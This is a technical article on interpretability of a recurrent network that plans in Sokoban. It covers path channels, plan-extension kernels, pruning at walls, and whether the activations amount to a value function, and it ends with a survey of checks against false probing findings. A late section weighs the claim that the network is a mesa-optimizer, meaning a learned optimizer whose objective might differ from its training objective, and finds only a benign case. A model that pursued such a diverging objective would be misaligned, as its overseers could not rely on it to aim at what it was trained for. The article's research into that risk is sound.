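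i = tanh(W_ie ∗ e + W_i1 ∗ h_below + W_i2 ∗ h_own + b_i)

j = σ(W_je ∗ e + W_j1 ∗ h_below + W_j2 ∗ h_own + b_j)

f = σ(W_fe ∗ e + W_f1 ∗ h_below + W_f2 ∗ h_own + b_f)

o = tanh(W_oe ∗ e + W_o1 ∗ h_below + W_o2 ∗ h_own + b_o)

c ← f · c + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

The symbol ∗ means applying a kernel at every square of the board. Each gate applies its kernels to the encoded board e, the output of the layer below and the layer's own previous output, then adds the results and a constant b. The function tanh maps this total to the range from −1 to 1, while σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1.

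Because of the difference between the two functions, the gates j and f can only scale values, while i and o can also change their sign. If i is −0.8, j is 0.9 and the old memory is empty, then c is −0.72 and tanh(c) is about −0.62. If o is also −0.8, the two negative gates produce a positive output h of about +0.49. A researcher therefore can't tell from the sign of a single weight whether it strengthens or weakens an arrow.

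Taufeeque and colleagues looked for parts of this calculation that they could ignore. At the first tick of every step, they replaced one gate at a time with its average. Replacing i, j or o left the network unable to solve any levels, but replacing f lowered the solve rate by only 2.7%. Replacing the old memory c lowered it by 21%, as reported earlier. They therefore treat the first term of the memory update as a constant μ:

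h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)

On this approximation, a plan lasts because the kernels read it from the previous output and write it again at the next tick, not because the memory cells store it. The approximation is rough, since a loss of 21% isn't negligible, but it justifies looking for the plan-building procedure in the kernels.

The network has too many kernels to inspect one by one. Each of its 96 channels has four gates, and each gate has 64 kernels that bring in activations from the main layers, for a total of about 25,000. Taufeeque and colleagues ranked the inputs to a gate by the largest amount each one added at any square, then inspected the kernels for the top-ranked inputs. They also tried several standard methods, including automatic searches for the important connections, but these didn't work well on this network.

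### Where a path begins

A plan has to start from the picture of the board, x, which first goes through the encoder's two convolutional layers:

e = W_E2 ∗ (W_E1 ∗ x + b_E1) + b_E2

Nothing nonlinear happens between these layers or before the gate's own kernels. Substituting e into the first term of the o gate therefore gives a single kernel that acts directly on the picture:

W_oe ∗ e = A ∗ x + constant, where A = W_oe W_E2 W_E1

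A one-dimensional example with invented weights shows how kernels combine. Let the first kernel have the weights (1, 2) and the second (3, 1):

u₁ = x₁ + 2x₂

u₂ = x₂ + 2x₃

y = 3u₁ + u₂ = 3x₁ + 7x₂ + 2x₃

The result is a kernel with the three weights (3, 7, 2). It has three weights instead of four because u₁ and u₂ both use x₂. In general, kernels of widths a and b combine into one of width a + b − 1. The encoder's kernels have widths 4 and 4, which gives 7, and the gate's kernels have width 3, which gives 7 + 3 − 1 = 9. So A is a 9×9 kernel with a separate weight for red, green and blue at each position, 243 weights in all. (At the edges of the board the result is only approximate.)

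This also avoids the problem that the encoder's individual channels have no fixed meaning, because A stays the same if the channels are mixed in a way that W_oe undoes.

The input picture shows boxes in brown, targets in red and the agent in green, so the colours in A reveal what the kernel responds to. For the box-movement channels in the first layer, Taufeeque and colleagues found that A places activation ahead of each box, in the channel's direction, and behind each target. For a box-right channel, it looks roughly like this, with B for the box, T for the target and + for activation:

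```
board        .  B  .  .  .  .  .  .  T
box-right    .  +  +  .  .  .  +  +  .
```

The network therefore starts the route at both ends before its recurrent kernels act. One box-right channel, L0H17, is an exception because its kernel starts segments only at boxes and the agent.

These first segments are tentative. A linear kernel adds up separate contributions from each square, so a box contributes the same amount to the squares on its right whether or not there is a wall in the way. The wall can make a negative contribution, but this is also the same whether or not there is a box behind it. The network has to determine in later ticks which segments are possible.

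### Extending a path

The linear plan-extension kernels continue a path in the same direction. In a box-right channel, the forward kernel passes activation from each square to the square on its right, where the box would go next. The backward kernel passes activation to the left, where the box would have come from. The forward kernel lengthens path segments that start at boxes, and the backward kernel lengthens those that start at targets.

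Consider an invented row with an arrow of strength 1 at one end and a forward weight of 0.8, leaving out the gates. Each square receives 0.8 times the strength of the one before:

| Squares from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Weight 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

If the signal is multiplied by 0.8 at each square, it falls to 0.11 after ten squares. Growing the path from both ends helps, because ends ten squares apart meet in the middle, where each signal is still at 0.33. The lower row shows the effect of multiplying the weight by 1.2, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in the real network (described below).

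Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. Here is what a kernel from a box-right channel to a box-down channel should do with a single arrow:

```
box-right channel     added to box-down
.  .  .               .  +  .
.  1  .               .  .  +
.  .  .               .  .  .
```

If a box moves right from the middle square, the agent could then push it down from the square on the right. The box could also have reached the middle square by moving down from the square above. The first turn extends the path forwards and the second extends it backwards, so a single kernel handles turns in both directions.

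The turn kernels have smaller weights than the linear ones, so a path normally continues straight. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues say the network first extends plans in straight lines, then adds turns near walls or near arrows at right angles to the path.

The extension kernels have been called a transition model because they activate squares that a box could reach with its next push. That is a fair description of how a box moves, but it leaves out where the agent must stand to push it. After pushing a box to the right, the agent is on the box's left. To push the box down, it has to walk round to the square above, which may be a wall or unreachable. The turn kernels as described don't check whether the agent can get there. Other channels may do so, but without that check the kernels represent the movements of a box that can be pushed from any side.

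The clean patterns are also averages. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the kernels between individual pairs of box-down channels, many had the expected pattern but most did not. The average may still describe the channels' combined effect, since they all contribute to the same plan, but knowing that a kernel connects two box-down channels isn't enough to predict its weights.

The agent's route comes partly from the box routes. One set of kernels copies the box-down channel L1H17 into the agent-down channel L1H18 and shifts it up one square, because the agent stands above a box when pushing it down. L1H17 marks its arrows with negative activations, while L1H18 uses positive ones. The kernels leading to i and o have positive weights, so L1H17's negative activations make both gates negative, which together produce a positive output, as in the numerical example above.

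The agent-movement channels have their own linear extension kernels, which extend a path between the agent and the boxes. This fits Bush and colleagues' suspicion that their network first plans the box routes and then the agent's walks between pushes.

### Stopping at walls and targets

An extension kernel would continue a path forever if nothing stopped it, because it uses the same weights at a wall as on open floor. Taufeeque and colleagues found that in the box-right channel L1H13, the extension kernels take a finished path from L0H17 and spread activation onto squares where the path should end, including the target. The encoder and the channels that mark targets cancel this activation by adding negative contributions at those squares.

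At walls, the o gate becomes strongly negative, at least in the box-right channel L2H9, the channel examined most closely. In a standard LSTM, the o gate lies between 0 and 1, so it could only switch the output off. Here it can go down to −1, so a positive memory turns into a negative output, and the wall square ends up with a negative activation. The extension kernels carry this negative activation to neighbouring squares just as they carry positive ones.

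Negative contributions also remove arrows for moves the agent has already made. After each move, the network receives a picture with the agent, and perhaps a box, in a new position. Some of the encoder's combined kernels respond to the agent or the box with the opposite sign to the plan, which deletes the arrow for the last move. The plan gets shorter as the agent carries it out, and the network doesn't have to rebuild it from scratch.

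### Competition between directions

A box can often reach a target by more than one route. The network then has arrows for several directions at the box's square, but the agent can push the box in only one. Kernels with negative weights connect the short-term channels, so each direction weakens the others at the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

Here is an invented version with two directions. At each tick, the new strength of a direction is 1.5 times its own strength minus 0.5 times the other's, kept between 0 and 1:

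| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Right | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0 |

The difference between the two doubles at every tick until one disappears. Without the subtraction, both would grow to 1 within two ticks, and the agent would have two contradictory arrows. If they started equal, neither would ever overtake the other. The real network avoids such ties because its weights aren't symmetrical, and on average the down channels strengthen themselves more than the right channels do.

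Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism on a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, one down then right, the other right then down. Both routes appeared with similar strength in the first ticks. Within the next two steps, the route that started downwards took over and the other faded. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

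This test is well targeted, because removing a few specific kernels had the effect that the explanation predicts. But it used only one hand-made level and one pair of directions, so it doesn't show how often the mechanism determines which route is chosen in ordinary play, where one route is usually shorter and may connect before the other has formed.

### Carrying a negative value back from a wall

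Competition by itself could leave the network committed to a route that turns out to be blocked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a box-right path starts at a box on square 1 and runs into a wall at square 6. The wall square has an activation of −1, and the backward kernel carries it to the left at 0.8 per square:

| Square | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
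| Path from the box | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Carried back from the wall | −0.33 | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.64 | −0.80 | −1 |
| Total | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.39 | −1 |

The path's activations are now negative near the wall and weaker at the box. A box-down arrow at square 1 with a strength of 0.8 would have lost to the original 1, but it beats the new 0.67. The competition then removes the rest of the blocked path, and the network switches to the downward route. Each square only received activations from its neighbours, so no part of the network had to compare the two whole routes.

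Taufeeque and colleagues found this kind of backtracking on a 20×20 level that they designed for the purpose. The part of the plan they followed grew backwards from the target and went through three points:

1. At D1, the path could continue straight up or turn left. It went straight up, because the linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels. (Going up from the target means that the box would come down, so this part was in the box-down channel.)
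2. At D2, the path met a wall and turned into the box-right channel L2H9.
3. At D3, it met another wall, and the activation there became strongly negative.

The negative activation travelled from D3 back towards D2 and weakened the box-down arrow at D1. The alternative at D1 then became active, and the path along it eventually met the path growing from the box. The search had started at the target, so going back from D3 meant going in the direction the box moves. In this case, therefore, the forward kernels carried the negative activation.

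When the researchers flipped the sign of the negative activations on the wall squares near D3, the network no longer backed out. It continued the path through the wall, producing an impossible plan.

They then repeated the intervention on moves from 512 levels. They selected cases where the activation of part of a plan fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square had been negative in the same path channel. The intervention counted as a success if making the negative square positive prevented the drop. It succeeded in 85.1% of cases (±5.0) for the long-term channels but only 48.9% (±3.3) for the short-term ones.

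They attribute the difference to the other uses of negative activations in short-term channels, such as competition between directions and avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable. They expect that excluding those cases would raise the lower figure. This is plausible, but testing it would require identifying the cases without relying on whether the intervention worked.

Even the 85.1% is hard to interpret, because the intervention added positive support as well as removing the negative signal. In the invented row, square 5 receives −0.80 from the wall. Changing the wall from −1 to +1 replaces that with +0.80, which could keep the path active even if something else was weakening it. Setting the negative squares to zero would be a cleaner test, because it would only remove their contribution. Also, because the cases were selected, the figure isn't the share of all abandoned plans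 that negative activations explain.

This objection applies less to the wall test on the 20×20 level, because that test also showed the wrong route that resulted. Together, the two tests are good evidence that negative activations help prune blocked paths, especially for pushes far in the future. How much they contribute in ordinary play is less certain.

### Stronger weights for larger levels

If signals fade along a path, long paths should fail, and stronger kernels should repair them. Taufeeque and colleagues could check this on levels much larger than the 10×10 training boards. The network solves zig-zag levels only up to 15×15. It solves the backtracking level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. On a 40×40 version, the activations in the box-movement channels faded after about 10 to 15 squares, and the path never reached its goal.

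They multiplied by 1.2 all the kernels that bring in activations from the layer below and from the layer's own previous output, but left the encoder's kernels unchanged. The paths then stayed active for longer, and the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level up to 40×40. In the invented row, the same change raises 0.8 to 0.96 and the signal after ten squares from 0.11 to 0.66.

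When Taufeeque and colleagues used a larger factor, 1.4, on the 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop while activations on other squares changed erratically. Growing signals may explain this. In the invented row, a factor of 1.4 turns 0.8 into 1.12, so the signal would grow at every square, reaching about 3.1 after ten, if the gates didn't limit it. Stopping signals from the encoder would also become weaker relative to the paths, which may be why the network could no longer abandon a wrong path.

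This is some of the best evidence for the extension mechanism, because the researchers used it to repair a failure instead of just describing successes. It doesn't show that the kernels they identified are sufficient, though. Scaling only the path channels' kernels improved the network less than scaling every recurrent kernel. If fading paths were the whole problem, the two should have worked about equally well. Scaling every recurrent kernel also strengthens the competition, the target channels and the unlabelled channels, and some of those changes evidently help. Even with the factor of 1.2, paths fade out on much larger levels.

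### Training and unexplained behaviour

Guez and colleagues built no planning algorithm into the DRC, so these patterns of weights must have come from training. The agent's behaviour shows only roughly when they formed. In their earlier study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that extra thinking steps began to help within the first 70 million of its 2 billion training steps, which suggests that at least part of the mechanism existed by then. The benefit later grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, so either the mechanism kept developing or the benefit also depends on other things.

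The known kernels leave several kinds of behaviour unexplained. The researchers can't say how the network decides to leave one box half-way and work on another. They also noticed that paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The extension kernels can't produce this tendency by themselves, because they apply the same weights wherever the target is. Some other signal must steer them, perhaps from the unlabelled channels.

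Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle also sometimes makes the network choose a different route, even though the new route is no better. The kernels explain how both routes grow and why only one survives, but a researcher given a new level still can't always predict which one will.

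## Do the plan activations amount to a value function?

When two routes compete in the FAR.AI network, the one with the stronger activations survives. This resembles a search algorithm keeping the plan with the highest value, so the strength of a route's activations could be the network's estimate of how good the route is. A path channel would then hold both a plan and its value, with the active squares marking the route and the strength of their activations giving its value.

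In June 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues claimed that the plan activations amount to a value function, in a paper whose full title ended "finding a transition model and value function in an RNN that plays Sokoban". They dropped the value function from the title in December 2025, and the revised text says only that the activations "bear similarities" to one. The abstract of the conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, doesn't mention a value function. It describes negative values that spread back from obstacles and presents the kernels as only part of a transition model. The slides for their talk still list "sort of a value function" among the findings. Taufeeque and colleagues had probed the same network for value in 2024 and found no representation of how good each plan was.

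### The case for a value function

Standard methods for computing values work backwards from rewards. For a single box, let Q(x, d) be the return from pushing it in direction d from square x, and let x′ be the square where it lands. If the agent always makes the best push, then

Q(x, d) = r + γ max Q(x′, d′)

Here r is the reward for the push, and the maximum is over the directions d′ available from x′. Repeating this update spreads the reward at a target backwards along every route that leads there, one square at a time.

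The path channels work in a similar way. Targets start positive activations, and a backward plan-extension kernel gives each square a fixed fraction of the next square's activation. If we ignore the gates and the step penalty, the return shrinks by a factor of γ per square, and the activation shrinks by the kernel's weight. Obstacles start negative activations, which also spread along paths. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that competition between directions, combined with the sigmoid, approximates taking the maximum.

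The interventions described earlier support each part of this account. The network kept a blocked route when the researchers changed the negative activations at a wall to positive ones, and it kept two rival routes when they removed the kernels between the two directions.

The path channels resemble an action-value function (Q) more than a state-value function (V), because each channel has its own direction. But Q rates an action given the whole board, whereas the path channels treat each box separately, and each of the three layers has its own copy of the plan. A push that moves one box towards a target ruins the level if it traps another box. The push's activation could still reflect this if other channels weakened it, and Taufeeque and colleagues think that some negative activations do prevent such pushes.

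The weakest part of the argument is that the stronger activation wins, although it sounds the most convincing. This would be true of any quantity the competition acted on, even one unrelated to reward. To show that activation strength is a value, researchers have to connect the strength of a route's activation to the reward the route brings.

### Signals that travel the wrong way

The return from a push depends on what happens afterwards, not on how the box got there, so values spread only from later squares to earlier ones. Path activations, however, spread in both directions, as do the negative activations that prune them.

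In this invented row, B is a box, # a wall and T a target. The agent can walk round the wall, but the box can't get past it:

```
1  2  3  4  5  6  7
B  .  #  .  .  .  T
```

If a box were on square 5 or 6, the agent could easily push it to the target, so the return from doing so is high. Suppose that this would finish the level, that the wall has an activation of −1, and that kernels carry activations in both directions at 0.8 per square:

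| | Square 5 | Square 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Return from pushing a box right from here | 10.47 | 10.9 |
| Activation spread back from the target | 0.80 | 1 |
| Activation carried forward from the wall | −0.64 | −0.51 |
| Total activation | 0.16 | 0.49 |

On the 20×20 backtracking level, negative activation spread from the wall at D3 towards the target and weakened the arrows between D2 and D1. A box already on those squares could still have followed the traced path to the target, so the return from there was as high as before, but no box could reach those squares through D3.

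The activation on a square therefore seems to rate a whole route through the square rather than the return from there onwards. This could still count as a kind of value. The score A* gives a position, for example, also depends on the distance already travelled. But such a score should favour short routes over long ones.

### Two routes of different lengths

The agent loses 0.1 of reward at every step, so a longer route brings a lower return. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the path channels don't capture the length of a plan at all, which is a little too strong, because they saw activations fade after 10 to 15 squares on a 40×40 level. The fading resembles discounting, but only for paths that grow backwards from a target. When a path grows forwards from a box, its activations are weakest at the far end, where the box would be closest to its reward.

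Their more direct evidence is the earlier test with two unfinished routes stored in the network's memory. The left route had 13 squares and the right one had 7. Each was two squares short of the target, and the network kept the longer one. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test with three squares missing from the left route and two from the right, the network kept the shorter one.

Counting one step per square, the long route costs 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 more than the short one. Discounting makes the difference larger. If delivering this box finishes the level, the last push earns 11 before its step penalty, and a route of n pushes has a return of

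−0.1 × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + 11γⁿ⁻¹

With γ = 0.97, this is 8.52 for the short route and 6.54 for the long one. A score based on return should have favoured the short route in both tests, because the board was the same each time and the amount of a route already in memory doesn't affect the reward the agent would get by following it.

The two results also count against some other explanations:

| If the strength of a route depended on | Two squares missing from each | Three missing from the long route, two from the short |
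|---|---|---|
| Return | Short wins | Short wins |
| Number of squares already in memory | Long wins (11 against 5) | Long wins (10 against 5) |
| Share of the route already in memory | Long wins (85% against 71%) | Long wins (77% against 71%) |
| Number of squares still missing | Tie | Short wins |
| What the network kept | Long | Short |

Only the number of missing squares fits both results, provided that something else broke the tie. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the long route's higher activation at the target to the kernels that extend paths in a straight line. These are stronger than the turn kernels, so the shape of the last few squares may have mattered more than the length of the route. A bias between directions could also have broken the tie. On average, the down channels strengthen themselves more than the right channels do, and if left and right differ in the same way, the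 long route may have won because it was on the left. One extra missing square was enough to cancel the long route's advantage, whatever its source.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network's "true value" in this case is to pick a valid plan that is closer to the target rather than a shorter one.

### What one artificial example can establish

This test used one level, one network, and a memory that the network would hardly ever produce by itself. In ordinary play, both routes would start growing at the same time. If each end of a path grew by one square per round, a gap of 7 squares would close in about 4 rounds and a gap of 13 in about 7. The short route would connect first and suppress the other. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all routes one step at a time, finds shortest paths for the same reason, without comparing their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues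 likewise attribute the network's usual preference for short routes to the extension kernels.

A defender of the value-function interpretation could therefore reply that a learned estimate can be good in ordinary positions and fail when the network's memory has been artificially altered. The experiment rules out the strict claim that the activations always rank routes by return, but it doesn't show how closely they follow return in normal play, where the route with the higher return usually also connects first.

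Some ordinary levels could distinguish the two without any editing. Suppose a box can reach a target by two routes. One takes six pushes and has one corner, where walls force the agent to walk ten squares to get behind the box. The other takes eight pushes and has two corners that each need only two squares of walking. Counting from the first push, the six-push route takes 16 steps and the eight-push route takes 12, so the eight-push route has the higher return. But the kernels have fewer squares to fill on the six-push route, so it might connect first. Testing many such levels, and their mirror images to cancel any left-right bias, would be much more informative than the single example.

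### Return, preference or completeness

"Value" could mean at least three things. The activations could estimate return, so that differences between them reflect differences in reward. They could be preference scores that rank the options correctly but whose sizes have no meaning. Or they could measure how complete a plan is, meaning how close it is to connecting a box to a target without hitting an obstacle.

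Researchers could help to separate these by changing the step penalty, retraining the network and finding the path channels again. These are the returns for the two routes above, on the same assumptions:

| Step penalty | 7 pushes | 13 pushes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.16 | 7.63 | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 8.52 | 6.54 | 1.98 |
| 0.2 | 7.88 | 5.45 | 2.43 |

If the activations estimate return, doubling the penalty should widen the gap between short and long routes by almost a quarter, and removing the penalty should narrow the gap by about as much. A channel's output always lies between −1 and 1, so it can't equal a return of 8.52, and researchers would have to look for changes in the relative sizes of the gaps.

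A preference score doesn't predict the size of the gap. The short route is better at all three penalties, because discounting favours it even when steps carry no penalty, so the order of the routes should stay the same. The order would reverse only if the agent received a reward of more than about 0.34 per step, and then never finishing would be better than either route.

If the activations measure completeness, their strength should depend on the missing squares and the obstacles, and not directly on the penalty. With moderate penalties, this is hard to distinguish from what we would expect of a preference score. A large reward for each step could distinguish the two, because if the activations measure completeness, they should still be strong for a complete route even though the agent would get more reward by not following it. However, a network trained with those rewards might never learn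 to build routes, in which case the test couldn't tell us which explanation is right.

The agent that Bush and colleagues trained could provide a rough comparison without retraining, since its published penalty is only 0.01. But small differences in activation would be hard to attribute to the penalty. Lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the difference between the two routes by only a fifth, to 1.58, and the agents also differ in input, available actions and training length.

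Completeness fits the evidence best for now, because it explains why the network's choice changed when one more square was missing and why a wall weakens the arrows on both sides of it. The activations determine which route the network keeps, so in that limited sense they act as a preference score. But they aren't a stable preference between routes, because the network ranked the same two routes in opposite orders depending on how much of each was already in its memory.

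### Does the critic count squares?

The critic's training target includes the step penalty, so if the strength of a path doesn't capture its length, the critic has to get the length from somewhere else. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it "likely counts how many squares are active in the path channels", but they don't test this.

The network has the connections it needs to estimate the return from its plan activations. The final block receives only the last layer's channels, but these include path channels, and the block can sum the path channels' activations over all the squares. If each active square stood for one future step, the critic could combine this sum with the number of boxes left to deliver to estimate the return. In a level with one undelivered box, for example, 7 active squares would mean a return of about 8.52, and 13 would mean about 6.54.

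The critic can't use only the number of active squares, though. When a box gets stuck in a corner, its route should disappear, leaving fewer active squares. A critic that treated fewer squares as fewer remaining steps would raise its estimate just as the agent lost its chance of the finishing bonus. The critic would need some other signal that the box is stuck. The count would also be misleading in the first few ticks of a level, before the routes are complete.

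Researchers could test the conjecture by adding arrows to the path channels on squares far from any box's route and checking whether the critic's estimate falls by about the same amount for each arrow. They could also check whether the estimate falls as a correct plan gets longer during thinking steps. Even if both tests supported the conjecture, the critic's output would still have no effect on the agent's moves. The strength of the activations would determine which route the agent took, even though the plan's length influenced the critic's estimate.

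### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues connect the value function to a larger claim, that their network is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, such as the training process of a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that a mesa-optimizer's objective might differ from the one it was trained on.

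FAR.AI called the network a mesa-optimizer before anyone had worked out how it plans. In the 2024 post *Pacing Outside the Box*, the team wrote that it had replicated "the mesa-optimizer that Guez et al. (2019) found". At that point the evidence was mostly behavioural, and the team tentatively concluded in the accompanying paper that the network didn't search. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the claim with more support. They wrote that their work settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist, citing the network's planning process and learned value function. In the conference slides, they still call it a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

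The evidence that the network searches is stronger than it was in 2024. Routes grow in parallel, two routes for the same box can be active at once, and the network abandons blocked ones. However, it compares routes for one box at a time, and nobody has found it comparing complete plans for the level, including the order in which to move the boxes. The clearest examples of one route beating another also come from a few levels built for the purpose.

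The requirement for an explicitly represented objective is harder to meet. The network explicitly represents where the targets are, but the rule that a box should end up on a target is implicit in the kernels, which start paths at targets and boxes, extend them and stop them at walls. In the conventional tree search that Racanière and colleagues built for Sokoban, a researcher could make the program prefer long routes by replacing only the value network. In the DRC, the researcher would have to change the same kernels that build the routes. If the activations measured return, they would at least provide an explicit score, but the evidence above suggests that they don't measure it.

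Taufeeque and colleagues' slides define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. The network fits this definition much better, but fitting a looser definition is less remarkable. An earlier post from the same research programme, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes a maze network as "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points. That network works by filling dead ends, without ever proposing or scoring a route. The post says the network is too limited to be much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

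Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the network's value function differs from the training reward in a benign way: it leaves out the step penalty. This would be a small instance of the problem Hubinger and colleagues worried about. But the missing penalty is weak evidence of a different goal, since breadth-first search doesn't store a penalty for each step either and still finds the shortest route. If the timing of the kernels usually makes the agent take short routes, training has built the penalty into the way the network searches, and the difference between the value function and the reward appears only when someone edits the network's memory.

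Researchers could better test whether the network has a goal by moving the activations that mark a target to an empty square and checking whether the agent delivers a box there. Mini and colleagues often redirected their maze agent with a similar edit to a channel that tracks the cheese, but they found no stored route in that network. If the edit worked in Sokoban, the network would have a goal that researchers could read and change in its target channels, and it would also build plans to reach that goal. That would come closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the network would still need a score for comparing those plans.

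## Checks against false findings

A probe, a channel label or an edit can give a convincing result even in a network that doesn't plan. Researchers have developed a check for most of the ways this can happen. Many of these checks come from language research and neuroscience, and none of the main Sokoban and chess studies reports all of them.

### Answers that come from the probe

Researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input to check whether it could work out its answers from the board alone. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) builds this test into a definition. A network has "learned" an internal model of its world only if no equally simple function can extract the model from the input, and the model is "emergent" only if no such function can extract it from the output.

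The decoded Sokoban plan passes both tests. Probes on the raw board did far worse than probes on the activations. The network outputs only one number per action and a value estimate, which is too little to recover arrows for 64 squares. The output is harder to rule out as a source in chess. The player's move after next may already be legal, so it could stand out among the policy's lower-ranked moves. Training a probe on the policy output would test this.

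A raw-input baseline can also be unfairly weak, because the input may contain fewer numbers than the activations. Li and colleagues suggest passing the input through a random function that produces as many numbers as the real activations, then training the probe on its output. An untrained copy of the network can serve as this function, and Jenner and colleagues used one as their baseline in chess.

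A random baseline can score surprisingly well. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, probed networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The probe had to predict a value-like number, which was 0 throughout a failed attempt and rose towards 1 as a successful attempt neared its end. These are some of the r² scores on new attempts at familiar tasks:

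| What the probe received | r² |
|---|---|
| Activations of Pi0.5, a robot-control network | 0.74 |
| Activations of CLIP, a general image network | 0.67 |
| A random projection | 0.56 |
| Activations of Pi0, another robot-control network | 0.30 |
| The robot's own joint and gripper readings | 0.20 |

The random projection reached about three quarters of Pi0.5's score and beat Pi0. Much of the signal therefore doesn't depend on anything the robot networks learned. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues compare the networks with weaker baselines, such as the joint readings, but not with the random projection.

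Even if a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, it may only be combining simpler information that training made easier to read, such as the positions of walls, boxes and targets.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave it labels that the network had no reason to compute. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build such a control task in two steps for part-of-speech tagging, where the probe classifies words as nouns, verbs and so on:

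1. Assign a random label to each distinct word.
2. Relabel the whole dataset accordingly, so that "walk" might be an adjective wherever it appears.

A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. Its selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In Sokoban, each distinct 3×3 pattern of squares could play the part of a word and receive a random label from the five plan classes. Here are invented results for two probes:

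| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 62% | 28 points |
| Two-layer neural network | 94% | 88% | 6 points |

The two-layer probe is more accurate on the real labels, but it does nearly as well on meaningless ones, so its success is weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in part-of-speech tagging. Linear and bilinear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. (A bilinear probe multiplies two weighted sums of activations, as Jenner and colleagues' chess probe does.)

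Each label should be as common in the control task as in the real one. Suppose 60% of squares are labelled NEVER in the real task, but the control task uses all five classes equally often. A probe that always answered NEVER would get 60% on the real task and 20% on the control, so it would have a selectivity of 40 points without using the activations.

Low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe learned the labels itself instead of reading them from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored about 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones, a selectivity of 19.8 points. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. A language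 model has to represent which word it is reading, and a probe needs only that to look up the word's random label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task differs in kind from the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy there is to memorise each word's label. The 3×3 control for Sokoban also differs from the real task, because real plans also depend on squares further away. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the activations, instead of measuring accuracy. A probe that needs a lot of fitting then gets a worse score.

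The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but a highly selective probe may have calculated the property itself. Control tasks don't detect this because they measure how well a probe can memorise. Suppose the activations contain a map of a maze with a 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe can calculate the goal's straight-line distance from the entrance by giving each square a weight equal to its distance from the entrance. If the control task gave each whole maze a random number, the probe would fail because there are too many mazes to memorise. The probe would therefore look highly selective even though it had calculated the distance itself. A baseline trained on the map would reveal this.

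### Signals that follow the clock

Neuroscience has a well-known example of an apparent value signal that may have come from the passage of time. Researchers had reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, that seemed to represent the value of a single action. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward change occasionally. The researchers estimate each option's value on every trial from the animal's earlier choices and rewards, then check whether a neuron's firing rate correlates with that estimate.

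Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that this analysis can find values where there are none. The usual statistical test treats trials as independent, but estimated values change gradually and so do many firing rates. Two unrelated quantities that both drift slowly will often rise or fall together for long stretches. As a rough guide, n trials are worth only

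n_eff ≈ n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

independent trials, where a and b are the correlations of each quantity with its own value one trial earlier. If both are 0.95, 200 trials are worth about 10. The usual test on 200 trials accepts any correlation stronger than about 0.14. With only 10 independent trials' worth of data, chance correlations of around 0.3 are common, and about two thirds of unrelated pairs would pass.

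Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein ran the standard analysis for finding action-value neurons on simulated neurons whose activity drifted at random, and on recordings from unrelated experiments. The analysis wrongly classified many of these neurons as action-value neurons. One remedy is to check whether a neuron's activity fits the action values from its own session better than those from other sessions. They also warned that a neuron that seems to represent an action's value may instead represent how likely the animal is to choose that action, which usually rises with its value.

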